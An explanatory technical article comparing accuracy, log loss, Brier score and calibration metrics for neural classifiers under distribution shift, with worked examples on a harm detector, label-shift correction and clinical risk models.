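# Accuracy and likelihood as performance metrics for deployed neural networks under distribution shift

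## What do accuracy and likelihood measure?

A neural network classifier sorts inputs into classes, such as e-mails into spam and ordinary mail, or medical scans into healthy and diseased. Developers train the network on a large set of examples whose correct classes, or labels, they already know, then test it on other examples from the same collection. Once deployed, the network receives inputs from elsewhere, which can differ from the training or test data because, for example, a clinic has bought a new scanner or spammers have changed their wording. Such a difference is called distribution shift. Anyone who runs such a system needs a metric that shows whether it still works.

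Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. Likelihood, the main alternative, is based on the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. A wrong answer at 99% confidence therefore lowers the likelihood far more than a wrong answer at 51%, although both lower accuracy by the same amount.

### From an input to a label and a score

A network's last layer produces one raw score, often called a logit, for each class. These scores can be any numbers, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which makes the probabilities positive and makes them sum to one. For example, if a network that recognises cats, dogs and foxes gives a photograph raw scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, softmax converts them to probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The predicted label is the class with the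 highest probability, here cat, and the model's confidence is that probability, here 0.66.

Accuracy uses the predicted label and discards the rest. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) uses the probability of the correct label instead. For *n* inputs $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$ it is

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

and lower is better. If the photograph does show a cat, it contributes −ln 0.66, or about 0.42. If it shows a fox, it contributes 2.32. A probability of 1 on the correct label would contribute nothing, and a probability close to 0 contributes an amount with no upper limit. Machine-learning papers also call this quantity log loss or cross-entropy, and it is usually the quantity that training minimises.

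The Brier score uses the same probabilities but penalizes errors less severely. It is the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. For two classes, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, write it as $(p-y)^2$, where *p* is the predicted probability of one class and *y* is 1 if that class occurred and 0 otherwise. They credit Brier's 1950 paper with the first attempt at a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". Published figures may not be directly comparable because conventions differ. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, add up the squared differences over all the classes, which doubles the two-class figure. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's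 Uncertainty?*, divide that sum by the number of classes, which gives $(p-y)^2$ again for two classes.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain it with 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8: if the model is well calibrated, 80 of them should be correct. Few test sets contain many predictions at exactly 0.8, so evaluators group predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare mean confidence with accuracy inside each bin. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

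$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin *m*, out of *M* bins. One weakness of ECE, as Ovadia and colleagues point out, is that a model can score zero by predicting the overall class frequencies for every input. Another is that the absolute value hides the direction of the error. The signed calibration gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy, shows the direction and is positive when the model is overconfident.

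Temperature scaling is a simple method that often corrects miscalibration. It divides all of a network's raw scores by one fitted number, the temperature *T*, before the softmax step. With *T* = 2, the probabilities for the cat photograph become about 0.50, 0.30 and 0.19. They are flatter but in the same order, so the predicted label and accuracy stay the same, although NLL, the Brier score and ECE can change a lot. Engineers choose the *T* that gives the lowest NLL on labelled examples held back from training. Guo and colleagues found that the method cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) gives another reason to use it: temperature scaling removes differences in overall confidence between models, which can hide other trends in calibration.

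### What "likelihood" means here

In classifier evaluation, likelihood means the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label, $p(y \mid x)$. Two other quantities are also called likelihood, and the three are easily confused.

Likelihood can mean the probability of the input itself, $p(x)$, which is roughly how common a photograph like this one is among photographs in general. An ordinary classifier does not compute $p(x)$, because that requires a model of the inputs as well as the labels. Ovadia and colleagues distinguish methods that include such a model from those that deal only with $p(y \mid x)$. A low $p(x)$ may indicate that an input is unusual, but it does not measure whether the classifier's answer is right.

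The other is the likelihood function that statisticians use to fit models. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), a set of lecture notes, describes it as the joint probability of all the data points under a model with given parameters. Maximum likelihood fitting searches for the parameters that maximise this probability, which are the same parameters that minimise NLL on that data set. Fitting adjusts the network's parameters to a fixed data set, whereas evaluation computes NLL on new data without changing the parameters.

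A network can therefore have a good likelihood in the fitting sense and a poor one in the evaluation sense. Guo and colleagues explain that once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce its training NLL by raising its confidence. They observed this in a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100. Late in training, NLL on the test images got worse while the error rate on the same images fell from 29% to 27%, even though there was no distribution shift.

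### Two models with the same accuracy

Accuracy and likelihood can diverge much more under shift. In a hypothetical example, two binary classifiers, A and B, each assign 0.99 confidence to every answer on familiar inputs and are correct 99% of the time. When the inputs shift, both fall to 80% accuracy. Model A's confidence also drops to 0.80, while Model B's stays at 0.99.

| | Familiar inputs, A and B | Shifted inputs, A | Shifted inputs, B |
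|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99% | 80% | 80% |
| Confidence | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| NLL | 0.056 | 0.500 | 0.929 |
| Brier score | 0.010 | 0.160 | 0.196 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |

Accuracy alone can't distinguish the two models, because it falls by 19 points in both. Each correct answer from model B has a loss of −ln 0.99, about 0.01, and each wrong one has a loss of −ln 0.01, about 4.6, so the average NLL is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 4.6, or 0.929. The wrong fifth of the answers contributes 99% of that total. Model A's loss is higher on correct answers (0.22 each) and much lower on wrong ones (1.61 each).

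NLL is hard to picture, but undoing the logarithm helps. The quantity $e^{-\text{NLL}}$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to the correct labels, which is 0.61 for model A and 0.39 for model B. An uninformative forecast that assigns 0.5 every time has an NLL of 0.693. Model B has a worse NLL than that forecast, even though it gets four in five answers right.

Temperature scaling could in principle turn model B into model A. With two classes, a confidence of 0.99 corresponds to a gap of about 4.6 between the raw scores and a confidence of 0.80 to a gap of about 1.4, so the temperature would need to be roughly 3.3. But someone has to fit the temperature to labelled data. Model B is already calibrated on familiar data, so the best temperature there is 1, which changes nothing. Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that their training, validation and test sets all come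 from the same distribution.

The example is artificial in that model A assigns a confidence of 0.80 to every input, whereas real networks assign different confidences to different inputs. Model A's ECE is zero, but this doesn't help identify which fifth of its answers are wrong.

### Strict propriety

NLL and the Brier score separate the two models, and accuracy does not, because of a property called strict propriety. A scoring rule assigns a number to a forecast after the outcome arrives. The rule is proper if no forecast does better, on average, than the true probabilities. It is strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. Waghmare and Ziegel write the condition for a penalty *S* as

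$$S(Q,Q) \le S(P,Q)$$

where $S(P,Q)$ is the average penalty for forecast *P* when outcomes really follow *Q*. Under a strictly proper rule the two sides are equal only when *P* and *Q* are the same.

Suppose that, on the shifted inputs, the predicted class is correct with probability 0.8 and the model assigns it a confidence of *p*. The expected NLL is −0.8 ln *p* − 0.2 ln(1 − *p*), which has a single minimum at *p* = 0.8. The expected Brier score is 0.8(1 − *p*)² + 0.2*p*², which rearranges to 0.16 + (*p* − 0.8)² and has the same single minimum. Model B overstates its confidence by 0.19, which adds 0.19², or 0.036, to its expected Brier score and accounts for the whole gap between 0.160 and 0.196 in the table. Expected accuracy is 0.8 for every *p* above one half, so it is the same at confidences of 0.51, 0.80 and 0.99.

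Gneiting and Raftery (2007) classify the Brier and logarithmic scores as strictly proper. They call the zero-one score, whose average over many cases is accuracy, "proper but not strictly proper". The score gives credit when the class with the highest forecast probability is the true one, and splits the credit in a tie, so any forecast that gives the most likely class the highest probability gets the best expected score. Valdenegro-Toro says accuracy is not proper, but the difference is only in terminology, because his definition of "proper" requires that only the true distribution reach the best score.

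The linear score is the average probability assigned to the correct labels, without the logarithm. Gneiting and Raftery note that it is intuitively appealing but not proper. On the shifted inputs, model A scores 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.68 and model B scores 0.794. Higher is better, so the overconfident model B ranks first, and it could score higher still by assigning probability 1 to its predicted label every time.

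Strict propriety guarantees only that the true probabilities get the best expected score, and a deployed network almost never has the true probabilities. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that different proper scoring rules will rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. For example, the coin flip has a better NLL than model B (0.693 against 0.929), but model B has a better Brier score (0.196 against 0.250). Choosing between the two scores means deciding how heavily to penalise a confident error.

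The guarantee also holds only for the distribution that the outcomes come from, so training on NLL pushes a network towards the right probabilities for its training data. Model B's 0.99 is still right for inputs like those it was trained on, but it no longer receives such inputs.

### Four kinds of shift

How wrong the old probabilities become depends on what has changed. Researchers classify shifts by which part of the relation between inputs *x* and labels *y* changes.

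Under covariate shift, the inputs change while the relation between input and correct label, $p(y \mid x)$, stays the same. For example, an animal classifier trained on daylight photographs might start to receive photographs taken at dusk. The correct label for a cat is still "cat", but the network learned to approximate $p(y \mid x)$ from bright photographs, and its approximation may be poor for dark ones. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda on accidents in machine learning, describes the assumption that $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same as very strong and untestable. It describes the untestability as more troubling for safety, because a system that relies on the assumption could fail silently.

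In label shift, the frequencies of the classes change while the inputs within each class look the same. For example, flu is far more common in January than in October, but its symptoms are the same. The correct probability of flu given a patient's symptoms still changes. Suppose that 80% of flu patients and 20% of other patients have a fever with a cough. If 10% of patients have flu in October, Bayes' rule puts the probability of flu given those symptoms at 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 0.31. If 50% have flu in January, the probability is 0.80. A classifier fitted in October would therefore understate the risk in January, even if its probabilities were exactly right for October.

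The relation between input and label can itself change, which researchers often call concept drift. For example, a program might label flats as cheap or expensive for their city. A rent that was expensive ten years ago may be cheap now. The same input then has a different correct label, so fitting the old data better does not help.

Finally, an input may belong to none of the network's classes. If someone shows the cat, dog and fox classifier a rabbit, softmax still divides 100% of the probability among cat, dog and fox. NLL can't be computed for this input because it needs the probability of the correct label, and the network has no such label. When Ovadia and colleagues tested networks on such inputs, they reported how confidence was distributed instead of scoring answers. Ideally, confidence on these inputs would be low.

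Real changes often mix these kinds. A hospital in another city may have both a different scanner and sicker patients, and the fall in accuracy alone will not show how much each contributed.

### The 2016 safety proposal

The link between calibration and safety goes back at least to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which sets two goals for a model on a new distribution. The model should often perform well, and when it performs badly, there should be some sign of this so that the system can act cautiously or ask a person. Accuracy measures progress on the first goal, but measuring progress on the second requires a metric that takes confidence into account.

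The paper's motivating case is speech recognition. A system trained on clean recordings does very poorly on noisy ones and is often highly confident in its mistakes, a pattern some of the paper's authors had seen in their own work. In medicine, the same pattern could produce a wrong diagnosis with such high confidence that nobody flags it for human inspection. If a clinic sends every case with a confidence below 0.90 to a doctor, then after the shift the doctor has to review all of model A's cases, which is expensive. The doctor sees none of model B's cases, so 20 wrong answers in every 100 go unreviewed.

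The paper proposed training a speech system on a standard data set and then testing it on others, such as noisy and accented speech. The system would have to give "well-calibrated results (if not necessarily good results)" on these sets without losing performance on the original data. It could therefore transcribe accented speech badly and still pass, as long as its confidence fell as much as its accuracy. Model A would pass such a test and model B would fail it. A further aim was a single method that could estimate a model's performance on new data across many tasks, including sentiment analysis and computer vision. Three years later, Ovadia and colleagues ran a large comparison of a similar kind on images, text and online-advertising data. They measured accuracy, NLL, the Brier score and ECE as the inputs moved further from the training set.

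## Why can accuracy mislead when inputs shift?

Accuracy can stay the same while a model gets much worse at the most important part of its job. Accuracy ignores confidence, as the example of models A and B showed. It also treats a false alarm and a miss as equally bad, and it describes performance only at the class balance (the proportion of each class) of the test data. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) makes these last two points and adds that comparing accuracy between samples with different class balances is generally not meaningful. Comparisons of a deployed model's accuracy from one month to the next often have this problem.

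### A harm detector that keeps its accuracy

Suppose a company runs a classifier that flags 90% of harmful messages (its sensitivity) and leaves alone 95% of harmless ones (its specificity). At first, 20% of messages are harmful. Then the company bans many abusive users, and that share falls to 2%. The remaining abusers have learned to word their messages differently, so sensitivity falls to 50%, while specificity stays at 95%.

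| Per 10,000 messages | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 2,000 | 200 |
| Harmful messages flagged | 1,800 | 100 |
| Harmful messages missed | 200 | 100 |
| Harmless messages | 8,000 | 9,800 |
| False alarms | 400 | 490 |
| Correct answers | 9,400 | 9,410 |

Accuracy goes from 94.0% to 94.1%. Meanwhile the share of harmful messages that the detector misses rises from 10% to 50%.

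The drop in sensitivity and the change in class balance cancel out here. Accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by each class's share of messages. If only sensitivity had fallen, accuracy would have dropped to 86%, and the company would probably have noticed. If only the class balance had changed, accuracy would have risen to 94.9%, because harmless messages are easier for this detector and there are now more of them. With harmful messages at 2% of traffic, a detector that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate, and the large drop in sensitivity lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point.

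Counting missed messages doesn't help much either, since the count halves from 200 to 100. At its old sensitivity, the detector would have missed only 20. If harmful messages went back to 20% of traffic, it would now miss 1,000 in every 10,000 messages.

This is a mixture of shifts. Under pure label shift, a detector with a fixed threshold would still catch 90% of harmful messages. The fall in sensitivity means the harmful messages themselves have changed.

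The staff who review flagged messages would instead notice that precision, the share of flagged messages that really are harmful, falls from 82% to 17%. Most of that fall comes from the change in class balance, since precision would have dropped to 27% even if sensitivity had stayed the same. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) describes a real detector whose precision was 100% on a pool of data where the target made up all the cases, and 91% on a pool where it made up 82%. On a third pool, where the target made up only 10.5% of cases, precision was 18%, far below the roughly 95% expected by anyone who took the average of the first two as a fixed property of the detector. Bayes' rule predicted 17.7% from the third pool's prevalence (the share of positive cases) and the detector's error rates.

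### Average likelihood also depends on class balance

Using average NLL instead of accuracy would not have helped the company. Suppose the detector assigns a 0.82 probability of harm to every message it flags and 0.026 to every other message. These probabilities matched the frequencies of harm in the old traffic, so the detector was calibrated at first.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.0% | 94.1% |
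| Average NLL | 0.197 | 0.146 |
| Average Brier score | 0.052 | 0.043 |
| NLL on harmful messages | 0.55 | 1.93 |
| NLL on harmless messages | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Both averages improve, even though NLL on harmful messages more than triples. Those messages now have a tenth of their former weight, so the average depends more on harmless messages, where the loss was always low. Strict propriety doesn't prevent this, because it concerns different forecasts for the same population, not one model's scores on two populations.

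Hoessly (2026), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, makes the same point about medical risk models and recommends comparing Brier scores only within one population. Even populations with the same class balance may not be comparable. Hoessly considers three populations in which half the people have the outcome. In the first, everyone's true risk is 0.5. In the second, true risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the third, half the people are certain to have the outcome and half are certain not to. A model that predicted every true risk exactly would have expected Brier scores of 0.25, about 0.17 and 0, respectively. A rising score can therefore mean that the cases have become harder to predict, even though the model is as good as before.

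Measuring accuracy separately for each class would have revealed the problem. Sensitivity fell by 40 points, and balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, fell from 92.5% to 72.5%. In experiments on medical images, *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) found that balanced accuracy stayed reliable when only prevalence changed. But calibration error grew with the gap between prevalence in development and in deployment, and decision rules tuned on the development data did not generalize to deployment. Per-class figures require labelled examples of the rare class, though, and at 2% prevalence a random sample of 500 messages contains only about ten harmful ones.

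### Accuracy as a choice of costs

Accuracy also contains a hidden judgement about costs. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, make it explicit by giving a false alarm a cost of *c* and a miss a cost of 1 − *c*, with *c* between 0 and 1. Correct answers cost nothing. The expected cost per case, which they call regret, is

$$R(c) = c\,P(\text{false alarm}) + (1-c)\,P(\text{miss})$$

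where each probability is a share of all cases. At *c* = 1/2 both errors cost one half, so regret is half the error rate, and

$$\text{Accuracy} = 1 - 2R(1/2).$$

Before the shift, the harm detector raises false alarms on 4% of messages and misses harm in 2%. Regret at *c* = 1/2 is 0.03, and accuracy is 1 − 0.06, or 94%.

Choosing a model by its accuracy therefore treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. Flores, Schiff and colleagues give the example of criminal sentencing, where this would equate wrongful imprisonment with wrongful release. For a harm detector, someone might reasonably judge a miss to be 19 times as bad as a false alarm, which corresponds to *c* = 0.05. The choice of *c* greatly affects how serious the lost sensitivity looks. In the new traffic, regret at *c* = 1/2 is 0.0295, which is 16% higher than the 0.0255 for a detector that had kept its sensitivity of 0.90.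 At *c* = 0.05, the lost sensitivity nearly triples regret, from 0.0044 to 0.0120.

The value of *c* also determines where a user should set the threshold. If a message has probability *p* of being harmful, flagging it has an expected loss of *c*(1 − *p*), and ignoring it has an expected loss of (1 − *c*)*p*. Flagging has the lower expected loss whenever *p* is greater than *c*. So a user for whom *c* is 0.05 should flag everything with a probability of harm above 5%, provided the probabilities are right. If the model assigns a probability of 0.01 when the true probability is 0.10, this user will ignore a message worth flagging, while a user with a threshold of 0.50 would ignore it either way. Accuracy is usually measured at a threshold of 0.50, so it reflects only the second user's decisions.

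### How the Brier score and log loss average over costs

Users of the same model may have different costs, or the costs may be unknown when someone has to choose a model. One option is to average regret over many values of *c*, assuming that each user flags whatever scores above their own *c*. The Brier score does this with equal weight on every *c*, and log loss (NLL) does it with a weight of 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)) on each *c*.

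The proof for log loss takes only a few lines. Take one harmful message to which the model gives a probability of harm *s*. A user with a threshold below *s* flags it and pays nothing. A user with a threshold above *s* misses it and pays 1 − *c*. Adding up these costs with the log-loss weights gives

$$\int_s^1 \frac{1-c}{c(1-c)}\,dc = \int_s^1 \frac{1}{c}\,dc = -\ln s,$$

which is the message's NLL. For a harmless message the roles reverse. Users with thresholds below *s* raise a false alarm and pay *c*, and the integral from 0 to *s* comes to −ln(1 − *s*), again the NLL.

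With equal weights, the harmful message contributes

$$\int_s^1 (1-c)\,dc = \frac{(1-s)^2}{2},$$

which is half its squared error. The Brier score is therefore twice the average regret. Flores, Schiff and colleagues state in their main text that the two are equal, but with their costs this is off by a factor of two, and the proof in their own appendix ends with twice the average regret. Sharma (2026), in *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds*, uses the same costs and finds that a uniform weight of 2 gives the Brier score. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) lists the same weight. The slip has no effect on which model ranks first, though it would halve or double any estimate of actual costs that someone worked out from a Brier score.

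Statisticians call this the Schervish representation, after a 1989 paper by M. J. Schervish, though Flores, Schiff and colleagues trace the integral back to Shuford, Albert and Massengill in 1966. The representation covers every proper scoring rule for yes-or-no outcomes, and the rules differ only in how they weight the thresholds. *Learning Against Nature* (2026) credits a version of the idea to the statistician Leonard Savage. He described a proper score as the expected payoff from a portfolio of future yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to treat a patient, when the forecaster doesn't yet know which decision will come up.

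Log loss penalizes confident errors heavily because it gives extreme thresholds so much weight: 4 at *c* = 0.5, but about 101 at *c* = 0.01. If the score of a harmful message drops from 0.01 to 0.001, its NLL rises from 4.6 to 6.9, while its squared error barely moves, from 0.980 to 0.998. The drop hurts only users with thresholds between 0.001 and 0.01, for whom a miss is at least 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Squared error weights all thresholds equally, so this narrow range has little effect on it, whereas log loss gives the range much more weight. The weights also explain why model B beats a coin-flip forecast on the Brier score but does worse on NLL. If both classes are equally common, model B's decisions are better on average only for *c* between 0.2 and 0.8, and log loss gives more weight to thresholds outside that range.

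The right score for a safety application therefore depends on the decisions people will base on it. Log loss looks better where a miss could be hundreds of times worse than a false alarm. But the representation assumes that users treat the model's probabilities as correct, and it covers only two classes. Flores, Schiff and colleagues also hold prevalence fixed between training and deployment, and leave deployment shift to future work.

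### Correcting scores for a new class balance

If only the class balance has changed, and someone knows the new one, no retraining is necessary. The correction works on log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. If the old prevalence was $\pi_0$ and the new one is $\pi$, a score *p* becomes *p′*, where

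$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{\pi_0}{1-\pi_0} + \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

This correction applies Bayes' rule, replacing the old prior with the new one. When prevalence falls from 20% to 2%, the prior odds fall from 1:4 to 1:49, so the correction divides every message's odds by 12.25. A score of 0.50 has odds of 1, which become 0.082, a probability of about 0.075. A score of 0.90 becomes 0.42.

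Temperature scaling can't do this. For two classes, it divides the log-odds by *T*, and a score of 0.50 has log-odds of zero, so that score stays the same at any temperature. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* found that temperature scaling was not sufficient when prevalence changed. A method that also shifted the scores and weighted the classes by their new prevalence gave consistently good calibration.

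The correction assumes pure label shift. Flores, Smith and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable in many clinical settings, where a disease produces the symptoms and only its frequency differs between populations. They say label shift makes no sense in weather forecasting, where today's conditions produce tomorrow's weather.

In the harm-detector example the assumption is false, and the correction lowers some scores too far. It lowers the score for flagged messages from 0.82 to 0.27, which is closer to the true rate of 0.17. But it also lowers the score for unflagged messages from 0.026 to 0.002, which understates their true rate of about 0.011 by a factor of five. Average NLL improves again, from 0.146 to 0.092, while NLL on harmful messages worsens from 1.93 to 3.73. A team that knew its new prevalence, applied the textbook correction and checked only the average would conclude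 that the correction had worked.

### Log loss as accuracy over many class balances

The same correction gives log loss a second interpretation, in terms of label shift. Suppose a positive case has score *s* on a test set where both classes are equally common. If the prevalence changes to $\pi$, the corrected score is at least one half exactly when *s* is at least 1 − $\pi$, so the case gets the wrong label at every prevalence below 1 − *s*. For instance, a case with *s* = 0.9 gets the wrong label only when prevalence is below 10%.

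Now add up the errors over all prevalences, spaced evenly in log-odds. Even spacing in log-odds means a weight of 1/($\pi$(1 − $\pi$)) on each prevalence, and positive cases make up a share $\pi$ of the population. The case contributes

$$\int_0^{1-s}\frac{\pi}{\pi(1-\pi)}\,d\pi = \int_0^{1-s}\frac{1}{1-\pi}\,d\pi = -\ln s.$$

By the same argument, a negative case contributes −ln(1 − *s*). Flores, Smith and colleagues therefore describe the log score as an average of accuracy over class balances whose log-odds are uniform. However, a uniform average requires a finite range, and log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so "a total of error rates" is a more exact description.

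Even spacing in log-odds suits quantities that vary by orders of magnitude. Flores, Smith and colleagues explain that about half of the range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 then lies below 1 in 1,000. On an ordinary scale, less than 10% of it would. Harmful use of a widely deployed system could easily be rare enough for this difference to matter.

This is a reason to prefer log loss to accuracy when the class balance is uncertain. Accuracy on the test set measures performance at one class balance, whereas log loss covers all of them and also penalizes miscalibration. However, the argument applies only to label shift. A good log loss on old, class-balanced data means that the detector would cope with more or fewer harmful messages of the old kind, but it doesn't show that the detector would cope with new wording, which halved the sensitivity in the example.

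### The objection to averaging over everything

Averaging over every possible cost, as the Brier score does, can put the wrong test first, because nobody faces every possible cost. The main example in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) is a group of cancer patients, 20% of whom have a tumour that has spread to nearby lymph nodes. One test for the spread has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 50%, and the other has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95%. A doctor would want the more sensitive test, because missing the spread leads to a recurrence of the cancer, while removing the nodes unnecessarily is fairly benign. But the more specific test has the better (lower) Brier score. It scores 0.14 against 0.41 if the tests output only 0 and 1, and 0.117 against 0.139 if they output the observed frequency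 of disease for each result.

The same problem arose with risk models. A model that overestimated risk had a worse Brier score than one that underestimated it (0.171 against 0.154), although overestimating is the safer error in this setting. Operating on everybody is a sensible policy when missing a case is so much worse than operating unnecessarily, but it had a Brier score of 0.80, far worse than the 0.20 for operating on nobody. In a published comparison of rules for diagnosing Zika infection, a rule with 81% sensitivity and 58% specificity had a much worse Brier score than one with 29% sensitivity and 97% specificity.

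The regret formula shows where the ranking comes from. With outputs of 0 and 1, the sensitive test has a regret of 0.40*c* + 0.01(1 − *c*) and the specific test has 0.04*c* + 0.10(1 − *c*). The two are equal at *c* = 0.2. Below that the sensitive test is cheaper, and above it the specific test is. A surgeon who would operate at a 5% or 10% risk is well inside the first region, but the Brier score gives four-fifths of its weight to the second. (Averaged over all *c*, the two regrets are 0.205 and 0.07, exactly half the published Brier scores.)

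Assel and colleagues recommend net benefit instead, which is the share of patients who are true positives minus *c*/(1 − *c*) times the share who are false positives. At a threshold of *c* = 5%, net benefit is 0.169 for the sensitive test and 0.098 for the specific one. Assel and Vickers (2025), in *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*, later made the same argument against the F score, a combination of precision and sensitivity popular in machine learning.

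Their claim is narrower than the title of the 2017 paper might suggest. They say they have used Brier scores in the early stages of model development and have no general argument against them. They object to using the score to decide whether a test should go into practice or which of two tests is better for patients. They accept that net benefit needs outside information, namely a reasonable range of thresholds, but reply that nobody can use a risk model without some such judgement.

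The objection applies at least as strongly to log loss, because it puts even more weight on extreme thresholds. Flores, Smith and colleagues concede, citing Assel and colleagues, that the log score covers too broad a range of class balances to be clinically useful.

### Scores restricted to a plausible range

Flores, Schiff and colleagues reply by first showing that net benefit at a single threshold is regret in another form, equal to the prevalence minus *R*(*c*)/(1 − *c*). The two approaches therefore rank tests the same way when the threshold is known, and the dispute is about what to do when it is uncertain. In that case, Flores, Schiff and colleagues still average regret, but only between *a* and *b*, the lowest and highest values of *c* that experts consider plausible.

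The calculation first moves every score below *a* up to *a* and every score above *b* down to *b*. It then takes the Brier score, subtracts the Brier score that perfect predictions would get after the same clipping, and divides by *b* − *a*. As with the ordinary Brier score, the result is twice the average regret. For a range of 5% to 20%, it is about 0.12 for the sensitive lymph-node test and 0.18 for the specific one, so the ranking now agrees with the doctor's. A similar version of log loss spaces the costs evenly in log-odds, but its printed formula is missing a minus sign.

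Flores, Schiff and colleagues reran the whole simulation and reported that the restricted Brier score ranks the tests almost the same way as net benefit at a 5% threshold. Part of the rerun looks wrong, because it gives the well-calibrated risk model a Brier score of 0.17, compared with 0.139 in Assel and colleagues, and ranks it behind a model that underestimates risk. A strictly proper score can't produce that ranking in expectation, since the two models differ only by a constant added to the log-odds. The figures for the two binary tests are right, and follow directly from the tests' sensitivity and specificity.

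A second example uses real data on breast cancer. Doctors may offer the drug tamoxifen to women whose risk is high enough, but guidelines disagree on whether that means 1.66%, 2% or 3%. Flores, Schiff and colleagues compared two logistic regression models with two versions of XGBoost, a method based on decision trees. They had modified one XGBoost version to concentrate on the 2% threshold. This version's probabilities are poor in general, and it came last on ordinary log loss, with 0.193 against about 0.155 for the others. But its probabilities are good in the range where the treatment decision falls, and it came first on log loss restricted to 1.66–3%, with 0.0123 against 0.0153.

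The clipped scores are proper but no longer strictly proper, because they ignore any difference outside the range. With a range of 5% to 20%, a harmful message gets the same penalty whether its score was 0.04 or 0.0001. This does no harm if the range is right. But if the stakes later rise and users start to act on risks of 1%, the clipped score won't show which model to trust at that level. For a safety monitor, it therefore seems wise to report an unclipped score as well.

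Other researchers weight the thresholds without cutting any off. Zhu, Zheng and Chan (2024), in *Weighted Brier Score*, centre a bell-like distribution on the threshold that experts prefer. Flores, Schiff and colleagues object that practitioners can't easily say how wide such a distribution should be, but can usually give a lowest and a highest value. Sharma considers several plausible distributions and derives the weights with the best worst-case guarantee. In one example, the guarantee was 30% tighter than the Brier score's. But when Sharma trained simple models on synthetic data, the new weights gave no consistent advantage. Log loss did best when the model had the right form, and when it had the wrong form, the new weights beat log loss but not the Brier score. Restricting or reweighting a score is easier to justify for evaluation than for training.

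### An example from intensive care

Flores, Smith and colleagues apply the same clipping to class balance. They fix the cost, choose the lowest and highest plausible prevalence, and average performance over that range, weighting it evenly in log-odds. Their example applies APACHE IV, a standard severity score that predicts whether a patient will die in hospital, to the public part of eICU, a database of intensive-care patients.

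Accuracy and AUC-ROC were both higher for African American patients than for Caucasian patients. AUC-ROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor. The advantage in accuracy came entirely from the groups' different death rates. When Flores, Smith and colleagues reweighted both groups to the same death rate, accuracy was lower for African American patients at every rate between the two groups' actual ones.

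Recalibrating the predictions within each group then showed how much miscalibration had reduced performance. Among African American patients, the predictions more sharply separated those who died from those who survived, which is why AUC-ROC was higher, but the probabilities were badly miscalibrated. Among Caucasian patients, miscalibration caused almost no loss. AUC-ROC doesn't measure miscalibration because it depends only on the order of the scores. The restricted log score measures both effects in the same units, and it showed that miscalibration outweighed the better separation.

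About 10% of patients died and about 10% were African American, so the comparison rests on too few deaths to support a conclusion about the patients. Flores, Smith and colleagues say that the gap is well within the 95% confidence interval. On the full database, they found that predictions were of similar quality for both groups and that most of the difference in clinical usefulness came from the difference in death rates.

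## What makes likelihood fall under shift?

A deployed network's NLL can rise because the new inputs are harder for anyone to classify, because the network fails to use evidence in them, or because it is more confident than its accuracy justifies. Recalibration fixes only the overconfidence. A standard decomposition of the loss shows how much each cause contributes, which the total NLL alone does not.

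### Calibration error and refinement error

Take all the inputs that receive the same forecast *s*, which lists a probability $s_k$ for each class *k*. Let $c_k$ be the frequency with which class *k* actually occurs among those inputs. For model B on shifted inputs, *s* is (0.99, 0.01) and *c* is (0.80, 0.20), with the predicted class first. The average loss on these inputs is $-\sum_k c_k \ln s_k$. Adding and subtracting $\sum_k c_k \ln c_k$ gives

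$$-\sum_k c_k \ln s_k = \underbrace{\sum_k c_k \ln\frac{c_k}{s_k}}_{\text{calibration error}} \;+\; \underbrace{\Bigl(-\sum_k c_k \ln c_k\Bigr)}_{\text{refinement error}}$$

and averaging over all the forecasts gives the decomposition of expected NLL.

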